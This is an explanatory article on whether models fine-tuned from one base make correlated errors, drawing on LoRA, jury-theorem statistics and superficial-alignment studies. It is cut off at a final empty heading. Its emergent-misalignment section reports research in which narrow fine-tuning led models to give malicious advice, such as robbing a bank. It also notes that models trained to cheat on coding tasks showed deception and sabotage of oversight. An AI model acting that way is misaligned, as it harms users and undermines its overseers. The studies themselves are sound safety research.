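# How far fine-tuned descendants of one base model diverge from each other

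## Base models, fine-tunes and what would count as independent judgment

A base model is a neural network that a developer has trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers it multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Few people use a base model as it is. Developers train it further on a smaller body of material to produce a fine-tune, or descendant. One base can have many descendants, such as a chat assistant, a coding model and a model that grades other models' answers. Two descendants of the same base are sibling models.

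People who use several models on one problem, as a voting panel or as reviewers of each other's work, usually hope that one will catch what another misses. That hope is reasonable only if the models make different mistakes. Models fine-tuned from the same base can sound very different, but it is not obvious whether their mistakes differ too.

### How one base becomes many models

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts, each with a response worth imitating. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model gives every token of that response a higher probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the starting weights as Φ₀ and the finished ones as Φ₀ + ΔΦ. Researchers now often call ΔΦ, a fine-tune's weights minus its base model's, a task vector.

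In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and needs no examples to imitate. A scorer, such as a program that checks the answer or a second model trained on human preferences, grades the responses, and the update makes the higher-graded ones more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common version in which the model generates several responses to the same prompt and the update compares each grade with the group's average. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used GRPO in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* to train three models from different developers as judges that pick the better of two responses.

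Either method can update every weight in the network. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, each such descendant is another 175 billion numbers to store. This expense led Hu and colleagues to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For one weight matrix W₀, the fine-tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, which is small, and the constant α scales the addition. At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the fine-tune begins as an exact copy of its base.

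A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an ordinary size in models of seven or eight billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning can change each of them separately. At rank 8, A and B have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in the original. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and made additions to only two kinds of attention matrix, which cut the file for one descendant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred descendants plus the shared base then take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

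LoRA can change every entry of W₀, because the product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Comparing 65,536 trained numbers with 16.8 million therefore doesn't quite measure how far a fine-tune can stray from its base. Rank 8 restricts the pattern of the change, since the addition computes eight numbers from the input and uses them to mix eight fixed output vectors, but the formula doesn't cap the size of the result. A higher r loosens the restriction, and at full rank on every matrix LoRA can express roughly what full fine-tuning can. Experimenters use a wide range of ranks. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied r from 1 to 512. On the matrix above, r = 512 would mean 4.2 million trained numbers, a quarter of the number in the full matrix.

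The word "base" is also used more loosely than the definition suggests. Hossain and colleagues trained their GRPO judges from "Instruct" releases, which the developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Nief and colleagues mainly used such models too. Siblings that start from one of these releases share a round of fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so they are presumably closer to each other than siblings fine-tuned separately straight after pretraining.

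### Weights, mechanisms, behavior and errors

Models fine-tuned from the same base can differ in their weights, internal mechanisms, behavior and errors. How much they differ in one of these is a poor predictor of how much they differ in the others.

Weights are the easiest to compare, because models fine-tuned from the same base normally share an architecture, so one can subtract one set of weights from the other. But the size of the difference doesn't reliably show how differently the models behave. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, and the connections on either side to match, changes the weights a lot but leaves the network computing exactly the same function. A much smaller change in the right place may determine whether a model refuses a request.

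A model's internal mechanisms are the computations its weights carry out. Researchers describe them in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that represents something, such as a language, a person or the end of a line. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. Two fine-tunes of the same base model may reach the same answer through the same circuit or through different ones, and you can't tell which from the answer alone.

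Behavior is what a user sees, including the language, tone and length of a model's responses and which requests it refuses. Errors are narrower, covering only which questions the model gets wrong. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, define error correlation in the usual way for questions with right and wrong answers. Each model scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the two models' scores are correlated over the same questions. For fine-tunes of a single base, they instead use whether one fine-tune's average score on its own task rises and falls with another fine-tune's average score on a different task. Because the test sets differ, a high correlation would show that a strong base improves both models, but not whether they make the same mistakes.

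Two fine-tunes of one base model can behave very differently and still make the same errors. Suppose a base model gets 30 of 100 factual questions wrong, and a developer fine-tunes it on French conversations until it answers everything in French. Its transcripts would share hardly a word with those of an English-speaking sibling, yet it may well repeat all 30 mistakes in French, such as naming the wrong capital for the same country. Someone who asked both models would then learn nothing from the second answer about whether the first was right. Similarly, a model tuned to act as a harsh referee could raise sharper objections than its sibling but overlook the same flaw. Conversely, two models with an identical house style might fail on quite different questions.

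### Independence given the truth

For the purposes of a panel or review, two models judge independently if their errors are uncorrelated, conditional on the correct answer. Knowing that one model missed a question then doesn't help predict whether the other did.

The words "given the truth" are needed because good judges agree a great deal, and for good reason. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, make the point with two competent jurors. A "guilty" from one juror makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, which in turn makes a "guilty" from the other more likely. Their opinions are dependent, and one would worry if they weren't. So the condition that jury theorists normally use, state-conditional independence, takes the true state of the world as fixed and rules out any dependence that remains. (For two judges with right-or-wrong answers, zero correlation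 and independence come to the same thing. With three or more judges, full independence is a stronger condition, since a group can show patterns that no pair reveals.)

Independence is a condition of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. If each member has the same probability above one half of being right, and their errors are independent, then larger groups are right more often, and the probability of a correct majority approaches one as the group grows. Under these conditions, nine members who are each right 74% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time.

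A common cause can make votes dependent even when no voter influences another. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant on sunny days. Even given that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is out, which makes it more likely that the next juror will acquit too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a secret ballot does not remove the problem. It stops votes from affecting one another, but the voters still share witnesses, concepts and methods. The resulting correlation is usually positive, so they tend to err on the same cases.

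Sibling models can make the same errors because they share a base. Even if an operator runs two of them on separate machines with no communication between them, a falsehood from the pretraining text can still appear in both answers.

How much harm this does to a large group depends on how often the shared influence misleads. Dietrich and Spiekermann work out a simple case in which each judge is right with probability p, above one half, on easy problems and with probability 1 − p on hard ones, where the shared evidence is misleading. Once the problem is fixed, the judges err independently. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the proportion of easy problems, not one. Suppose nine problems in ten are easy and p is 0.8. Each judge is right 74% of the time overall, as in the earlier example, but nine judges now reach a correct majority in about 88% of cases. No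 group, however large, can exceed 90%, because adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely on the hard problems.

The error correlation between any two judges in this example is about 0.17. Ladha (1991) showed in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* that Condorcet's conclusion survives correlated votes if the average correlation is small enough, but 0.17 is too high here for the group to approach certainty. Adding judges can still help when their votes are dependent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a related theorem in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

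Holding the common causes fixed along with the truth restores independence in a sense. Given the weather, the jurors are independent again, and sibling models might be roughly independent given everything they took from their base. But this is little help to anyone who has to rely on their verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once all the common causes are held fixed, some of them will be misleading, and in those cases each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. The theorem's other premise, that each judge is competent, then fails.

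Models with different origins can also make the same errors, because some questions are hard for everybody. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, allows for this by sorting questions into three groups according to how much human annotators disagreed about them. Within each group, Kohli estimated how often each AI judge gives each answer when a particular answer is correct, drew simulated votes independently at those rates, and compared the simulated majority with the real one. If the real majority does worse, that suggests the judges depend on each other beyond what this measure of difficulty explains. Comparisons between fine-tunes of one base model need a similar allowance. Their errors will almost certainly correlate to some degree, so the useful test is whether they correlate more than the errors of equally able models from different bases.

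### What a correlated panel is worth

Suppose n judges each estimate some quantity, the error of each has variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m fully independent judges of the same quality the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number, the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the group:

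m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Kohli applies it to panels of AI judges, as do Hossain and colleagues. Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to about two independent judges. For ten judges, the formula gives 10/8.2, or about 1.2, at ρ = 0.8; 10/5.5, or about 1.8, at ρ = 0.5; and 10/2.8, or about 3.6, at ρ = 0.2. The table also shows how many mistakes two models would share at each correlation if each missed 30 questions out of 100.

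| Error correlation ρ | Mistakes in common, out of 30 each | Effective number, 10 judges | Effective number, 100 judges | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | about 13 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 19 or 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | about 26 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero and the effective number of judges rises toward a ceiling of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.8, any number of judges is therefore equivalent to at most 1.25 independent ones. Two judges whose errors correlate at only 0.2 are equivalent to 1.67, which is more than any number of judges can reach at 0.8.

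The effective number describes the variance of an average, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Kaniovski (2008) proved one theorem in which positive correlation makes a jury less competent, and another identifying a family of distributions for which correlation does not affect competence. The ceiling also depends on every pair having the same correlation, whereas models on a panel drawn from two bases might agree closely within each set of siblings and much less between the sets.

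The formula doesn't account for a constant bias. If ten models overestimate every cost by 20%, plus independent random error, their errors have zero correlation but their average is still 20% too high. This is a concern with sibling models because they could all inherit a bias from their base model.

### Three views of sibling models

Disagreements about the independence of siblings are largely about how high ρ is and what could lower it. One view is that fine-tuning mostly selects from what the base model already contains, so siblings give essentially the same judgments in different styles. Another is that fine-tuning can produce a substantially different model, sometimes from a narrow set of examples, so siblings may judge differently. A third is that models from different bases already make such similar mistakes that changing the base adds less independence than one would expect.

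## The view that fine-tuning selects what the base model already holds

If fine-tuning mostly selects from what the base model already holds, a second model fine-tuned from the same base adds little to a panel, because both models draw on the same knowledge and have the same gaps.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this view its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

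To test this, the team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on just 1,000 prompts and responses, three quarters of them from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of another fine-tune of the same LLaMa model, trained on 52 times as many examples.

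But people can prefer an answer without checking whether it is correct. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used benchmarks with correct answers and found that a handful of examples were enough for a model to learn the right style, but not to reach its best performance in mathematics or on questions that combine several facts. Scores kept rising with more examples, following a power law. Further training also made the models better at using new knowledge, and the paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that giving a base model only the superficial part of alignment had limits. It was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the model still trailed the fully aligned one on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test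 of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Part of this dispute came from vague words such as "knowledge" and "format". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced them with task complexity, defined as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on a task. The hypothesis then becomes a claim that, for many tasks, access to a pretrained model's weights reduces the required program from very long to short. The program has to contain whatever the adaptation uses, such as compressed training examples, LoRA weights or a prompt, so its length puts all these methods on a single scale. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

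For three open models, programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong performance on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, more than 90,000 times as much. But the results also partly support the critics, because a model fresh out of pretraining typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best performance, and general post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. By this measure, the training that turns a base model into an assistant supplies much of the information needed for these tasks, so specializing the assistant afterwards takes little more.

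Like distance in weights, though, length in kilobytes is a poor guide to how similar two sibling models' judgments are. An instruction to reverse every yes-or-no answer takes only a few bytes, but it makes every right answer wrong. Looking at what fine-tuning changes inside the model helps more.

### Splitting the change into two parts

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of this kind. It compares a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, before and after fine-tuning. For each input, the difference between them is what fine-tuning changed. The average of this difference over many inputs is the shared part, which is the same for every input, and the remainder is the input-specific part.

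For LoRA, one can make the same split at each weight matrix. If z(x) is what the matrix receives for input x, ΔW is LoRA's addition to the matrix, and μ is the average of z(x) over inputs kept out of training, then LoRA adds

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The first term is the part shared by all inputs, and the second is the input-specific part, which averages to zero. Suppose a fine-tune adds (4, 1) to the hidden state for one question and (4, −1) for another. The shared part is (4, 0), and the input-specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each added vector has a squared length of 17, and the shared part accounts for 16 of that, or 94%.

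Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 models from seven architecture families, ranging from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Fourteen were instruction-tuned releases. The 26 benchmarks covered 17 tasks, such as commonsense, medical and legal questions, and nine behaviors. Four behaviors were traits, such as answering in French or as a pirate, and three were transformations, such as repeating the last word of the input. The other two, which the paper calls maps, were a letter cipher and a lookup table with arbitrary entries, which the model could learn only from the fine-tuning data.

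On the tasks, the shared part made up 83% of the squared length of the change in hidden states. The change for a typical input pointed in nearly the same direction as the average change, with a cosine of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. Untrained LoRAs with random weights reached 0.84, which weakens this evidence. Hidden states at the end of similar prompts are presumably so alike that almost any fixed matrix would shift them in the same direction.

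A better test is to delete one part and see how well the model still performs. Gröger and colleagues deleted each part separately, at every matrix LoRA had changed, and measured how much of the improvement over the base model remained.

| Benchmarks | Gain kept with only the shared part | Gain kept without the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
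| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

Average accuracy on the tasks was 0.620 before fine-tuning and 0.745 with the full LoRA, so keeping 85% of the gain means an accuracy of about 0.73. The three models that had never received instruction tuning also kept 85%, so the result doesn't depend on an earlier round of fine-tuning.

### One constant vector per layer

If a constant is enough, training it directly should work. Gröger and colleagues built a shift adapter, which freezes the original weights and learns one vector per layer. It adds that vector to the hidden state at every position, whatever the input. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the adapter has about 43,000 trained parameters, against 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues had already trained such vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems (*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, 2025).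 Their results came within seven percentage points of full training in every comparison.

Across the 17 tasks and 18 models, the shift adapter averaged 0.746 accuracy, against 0.745 for rank-8 LoRA. It stayed within 0.012 of LoRA on every task, and raising LoRA's rank to as much as 64 made almost no difference. The shift adapter did slightly worse on a separate benchmark of 500 concepts, where one model had to work a given concept into its answers. It scored 0.87 there, against LoRA's 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 2.

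The two methods also corrected largely the same mistakes. Of the questions that the base model got wrong and one method got right, the other method also got 82% right, compared with the 51% expected if each had fixed questions at random. LoRA can treat every question differently, yet its corrections overlapped with the shift adapter's about as much as those of two LoRA runs with different random seeds overlapped with each other (also 82%). All these models were trained on the same examples for the same task, so the overlap doesn't show how models fine-tuned from the same base for different tasks would compare.

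Gröger and colleagues conclude from these results that the base model already has the capacity for a task, and adaptation only has to push the model into a state where it uses that capacity. They call this the potentiality principle, after Aristotle's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it, and suggest that it also explains why random changes to a pretrained model's weights sometimes improve it. The timing of LoRA's effect fits this account. Across six generative tasks and behaviors, LoRA kept 83% of its gain when it was active only while the model read the prompt, and 12% when it was active only while the model wrote. Once LoRA had put the model in the right state during reading, the base model could write most of the answer without it.

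Two experiments suggest that a constant vector per layer cannot teach a model just anything, so its success can reveal something about the base model. One experiment used early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published it at many stages of pretraining, and found that a constant began to work only once pretraining had gone far enough. After nine billion tokens, LoRA could make the model answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while a shift adapter managed seven or eight, and the shared part of the LoRA on its own managed none. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter reached 38 to 41, and LoRA's shared part 37 to 40.

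In the other experiment, the researchers tried to predict success in advance. For six rules, such as classifying a list of made-up words by its first letter or by how many vowels it contained, they checked whether a linear classifier could read the correct answer from the hidden states of the untouched base model. Across 24 combinations of rule and model, the shift adapter never learned a rule that the classifier couldn't recover, and the correlation between the adapter's accuracy and the classifier's was 0.98.

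### What a constant push would mean for siblings

Suppose two siblings differ from their base only by such vectors. One answers question x with F(x, b₁) and the other with F(x, b₂), where F stands for the billions of frozen weights they share, and b₁ and b₂ are their sets of vectors. Because neither b₁ nor b₂ depends on the question, anything that makes a model treat one medical case differently from the next, such as noticing a symptom or recalling a drug interaction, has to come from F. Gröger and colleagues describe the frozen base as computing every difference between a model's answers to two inputs.

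This is the strongest argument that sibling models make the same judgments and differ only in style. If the base model has no usable representation of a fact or distinction, fine-tuning that acts as a constant push can't supply it in general, so every sibling tuned this way will lack it. Their errors should then coincide on exactly the questions that depend on it.

The argument doesn't show that sibling models would make the same mistakes everywhere. Later layers combine a constant vector with the rest of the hidden state, so the same vector can affect different questions differently. The shift adapters raised average accuracy from 0.620 to 0.746, so they corrected at least 33% of the base models' errors. Two siblings with different vectors could each correct errors that the other does not.

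How much that helps a panel depends on what the siblings were tuned for. A shift adapter raised accuracy on its own task by 12.4 percentage points but lowered the average on the other 16 tasks by 0.4 points, the same as a random vector of equal size. So a sibling tuned on law and one tuned on medicine would probably differ in skill on legal and medical questions, but score about as well as their base on a third subject. They could still miss different questions there despite equal average scores, but if training on other subjects barely changes their answers, both will mostly repeat the base's errors.

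### Redundancy, new content and short tasks

The argument holds only if fine-tuning consists entirely of a constant push. The experiments support only the weaker claim that a constant push is usually enough. If the two parts of LoRA's change simply added up, removing a part that carries 85% of the gain would leave 15%. In the experiments it left 61%, so either part alone can produce most of the gain. Two other ways of removing the shared part left 84% and 75%. The result also depends on where the average, μ, is measured. Gröger and colleagues normally measured it at the last token of the prompt. When they averaged over all prompt positions instead, the shared part alone kept 70% of the gain, and the model without it kept 93%.

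An ordinary LoRA contains both a shared part and an input-specific part. Two siblings might have quite different input-specific parts, which might lead them to different judgments on particular questions even where a constant would have worked equally well for each. The case for a mere change of style is stronger for the traits, where removing the shared part left only 33% of the gain.

A constant vector can also teach a model new content, so its success does not prove that the base model already held the answers. LoRA's shared part alone kept 64% of the gain on the lookup table, the lowest figure for any of the 26 benchmarks, and 84% on the cipher. But a shift adapter trained directly on either map could learn it, and in a further test, shift adapters stored about 200 table entries. Gröger and colleagues distinguish new content from what the base already held by testing on inputs outside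 the training set. A shift adapter trained on eight of a table's 26 keys was right on 28% of prompts with those keys and 0.1% of prompts with the others, whereas traits learned from a few examples carried over to new prompts.

LoRA can learn more than a constant shift. It learned tables of 500 entries with about 95% accuracy, and its shared part alone kept only 14% of the gain, compared with 76% for tables of 100 entries. On the vowel-counting rule, where chance is one in three, shift adapters scored 0.36 and 0.37 on two models, while rank-64 LoRAs scored 0.52 and 0.55. These scores are modest, but they show that fine-tuning added something the base lacked. A sibling trained on a large archive that the base never saw may be closer to the 500-entry table than to the pirate example.

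Low rank might also have forced LoRA toward a constant, so Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices on the nine behaviors without the rank limit. On the traits and transformations, the shared part made up 95% of the squared length of what the update added, compared with 90% for LoRA. Yet the shared part alone kept less of the gain than it did with LoRA, at 69% against 87% on the traits, 74% against 91% on the transformations, and 54% against 79% on the maps. Results varied widely between models, and on SmolLM2-1.7B the shared part alone kept just 2% of the gain across the traits and transformations. A large constant component in the weights or hidden states is therefore a poor guide to how much of the behavior depends on it.

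Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the researchers could not delete one part of the change as they had with LoRA. They could only measure the hidden states, which moved in much the same pattern, with a cosine of 0.90 and a shared part of 81%. Random LoRAs also have a high cosine, so this is weak evidence about whether a constant would have been enough. Full fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.718, below both LoRA and the shift adapter. It can make any change LoRA can, so 0.718 can't be its limit. The lower accuracy more likely comes from the 500 training steps or the way the researchers ran them.

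The choice of benchmarks favors the selection view. All 17 tasks are multiple-choice or classification questions, and many of the models could do them well before fine-tuning. In 325 of the 918 LoRA runs, fine-tuning added less than five percentage points. The traits and transformations used only 80 training instructions each. A research assistant would normally receive much more training and would have to do long projects in which an early choice of method affects everything after it. None of the 26 benchmarks tests whether a constant push is enough for such work.

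## The view that fine-tuning can produce a substantially different model

According to the opposing view, a small change in a model's weights can cause a large change in its behavior. Two models fine-tuned from the same base could then judge the same case differently, even if fine-tuning added no knowledge to either.

Fine-tuning can produce a substantially different model partly because of how language models write. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and picks a token with a high score. Suppose "safe" scores 5.01 and "unsafe" scores 5.00. Lowering the first score by 0.02 reverses the answer, and because the model reads its own output before choosing the next token, the rest of the response will probably justify the new word. The model also uses the same weights for every topic, so an update that makes bad advice about cars more likely may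 change its advice about money too.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior by updating very few weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites work in which Morris and colleagues taught a model to solve mathematics problems by updating just 13 parameters. Thirteen numbers can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability, as the selection view would predict. Both views can accept this result, but they disagree about whether the resulting differences in behavior amount to different judgment.

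### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security vulnerability. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

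To measure emergent misalignment, researchers sample many answers to a fixed list of questions and have another model grade them. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, uses 50 answers per question and 400 in total. The rate of misaligned answers can be low. Betley and colleagues reported 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reran their recipe and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3% to 10.1%. At that rate, someone who asked the model a single question would most likely notice nothing wrong.

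Fine-tuning on wrong advice in subjects other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight such subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They generated a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong response to each question, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each type. They then asked every copy 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the wrong-advice datasets produced more misalignment than insecure code did. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

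The copies trained on correct code and correct advice did not become misaligned, so further training of this kind was not enough on its own to cause the misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. At least some of this gap comes from the grading, because copies trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

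Wang and colleagues tested whether the bad examples merely wore away GPT-4o's safety training by repeating the experiment on a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This version scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow problems, and afterwards became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version had.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's o3-mini and a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it gives the model far less information than a written example with thousands of tokens to imitate. The training still worked, which suggested to them that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

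More recent open models show the same pattern. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. This is a very large change from a narrow dataset, though the figure isn't directly comparable with the roughly 5% for insecure code, since the models, questions and graders all differ.

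The effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. When they used human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 200 benign examples were enough to remove the misalignment completely. If a developer can reverse a change with so few examples, the fine-tuned model probably still has its earlier dispositions, and the training seems to have changed which ones it acts on.

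### Where misaligned fine-tunes misbehave

The rate of misbehavior varies a good deal between questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, the OLMo fine-tune trained on wrong career advice misbehaved most often on questions about safety and harm, and less often on questions about its worldview or everyday relationships. For siblings, this variation matters more than the average rate, because two models can give bad answers equally often but to different people.

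In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of emergent misalignment in the training process, the pretrained model and the data. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and, for some runs, Microsoft's Phi-4. In most cases, the better a model had learned its narrow dataset, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. They then trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no meaningful difference, so at least in this setting, changing the schedule did not produce a different kind of model.

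Next they compared each misaligned model with the pretrained model it ultimately came from, question by question. On 320 questions designed to reveal harmful behavior, the two sets of scores differed significantly for all seven fine-tunes, but they also correlated significantly for six of the seven. The average correlation was 0.30, or about 9% of the variation between questions. The internal activations that a question produced before fine-tuning predicted more, 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. So a fine-tune's bad behavior is partly predictable from the model it started as, and fine-tunes of the same model will share that part.

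Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can produce a substantially different model comes from Zhang and colleagues. They fine-tuned one model on different narrow datasets, and the resulting models did not misbehave on the same questions to the same degree. They point out that the models would have done so if the starting model alone determined their behavior. The training data affected which questions led to harmful behavior.

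Their experiments also make it less clear how the fine-tuning data changes a model. They built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, pairing each question with either its most upvoted or its most downvoted answer. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. The misalignment from upvoted answers fits poorly with the clean controls that Wang and colleagues obtained on GPT-4o. It suggests that some of the change comes from the model forgetting its earlier safety training, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues discuss. A model that forgets in this way has moved back toward its pretrained ancestor rather than become a new and independent judge.

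Unexpected generalization also occurs with behavior that isn't harmful. Betley and colleagues later described "weird generalization", which Zhang and colleagues summarize as narrow behavior in the fine-tuning data generalizing to broader behavior. Operators therefore can't reliably predict from a fine-tune's stated purpose how it will differ from other models fine-tuned from the same base.

Fine-tuned siblings can differ greatly from their base model and still resemble each other. Wang and colleagues examined nine misaligned copies of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on a different subject, and found that largely the same internal features had become more active. The most important of these represents what they call a toxic persona. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature made it misaligned without any fine-tuning, and steering the misaligned copies away from it suppressed their misalignment.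 The nine training sets had little in common except that their content was wrong, and they all appear to have brought out a persona that GPT-4o could already adopt. A reviewer model and an author model fine-tuned separately on different bad data might therefore go wrong in the same way.

### Specialists near the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola provide a different kind of evidence, without fine-tuning in the usual sense. They added a small random number to every weight of a pretrained model, tested the result, and repeated this hundreds or thousands of times. This amounts to randomly sampling possible siblings with weights close to the original's. For large models, many of the copies were better than the original at some task, although one might expect nearly all of them to be worse.

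They measured how common these copies are with a quantity called solution density. If θ stands for the original weights, s(θ) for the model's score on a task and ε for the random change, the density at margin m is

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which was 0.005 in these experiments. If the original model scores 60% and 120 of 1,000 random copies score at least 65%, the density at a margin of five points is 0.12.

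In the Qwen2.5 family, density rose steadily with model size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The share of copies that at least matched the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

The second quantity, spectral discordance, describes whether the same copies do well at everything. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, which covered mathematics, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order and classifying chemical reactions. They computed the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks, took the average and subtracted it from one:

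D = 1 − (average correlation between tasks)

Discordance, D, is near 0 if the copies that do best in mathematics also do best in chemistry, and near 1 if the rankings in the two subjects are unrelated. It can reach about 1.17 for seven tasks if copies that are strong in one task tend to be weak in others. Discordance rose with every increase in model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the pretrained weights of a large model sit in a "thicket" of specialists, each better than the original at some tasks and worse at others.

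Both measures could also reflect chance. If copies gained and lost a few answers at random, about half would match or beat the original on any test, so δ(0) would be around 0.5. Their ranks on different tasks would be unrelated, so discordance would be close to 1. If random damage affects larger models less than small ones, both numbers would rise with size even without specialists. The density of copies that gained at least five points also rose, which is harder to explain by chance on a large test. The best check, though, is whether a copy that did well on one set of questions also does well on new ones from the same task.

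An experiment by Gan and Isola with a much smaller network suggests that real variety among copies of a model might come from what the model learned in pretraining. They pretrained a simple model to continue curves such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves. After pretraining on the full mixture, random copies continued a given curve in many different ways, some of them correct. When the model had been pretrained only on straight lines, the copies all did nearly the same thing. For language models, Gan and Isola accept much of the view that further training selects or sharpens skills the model already has, and they describe their results as consistent with it. Gröger and colleagues also suggest this view.

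### Voting over random copies

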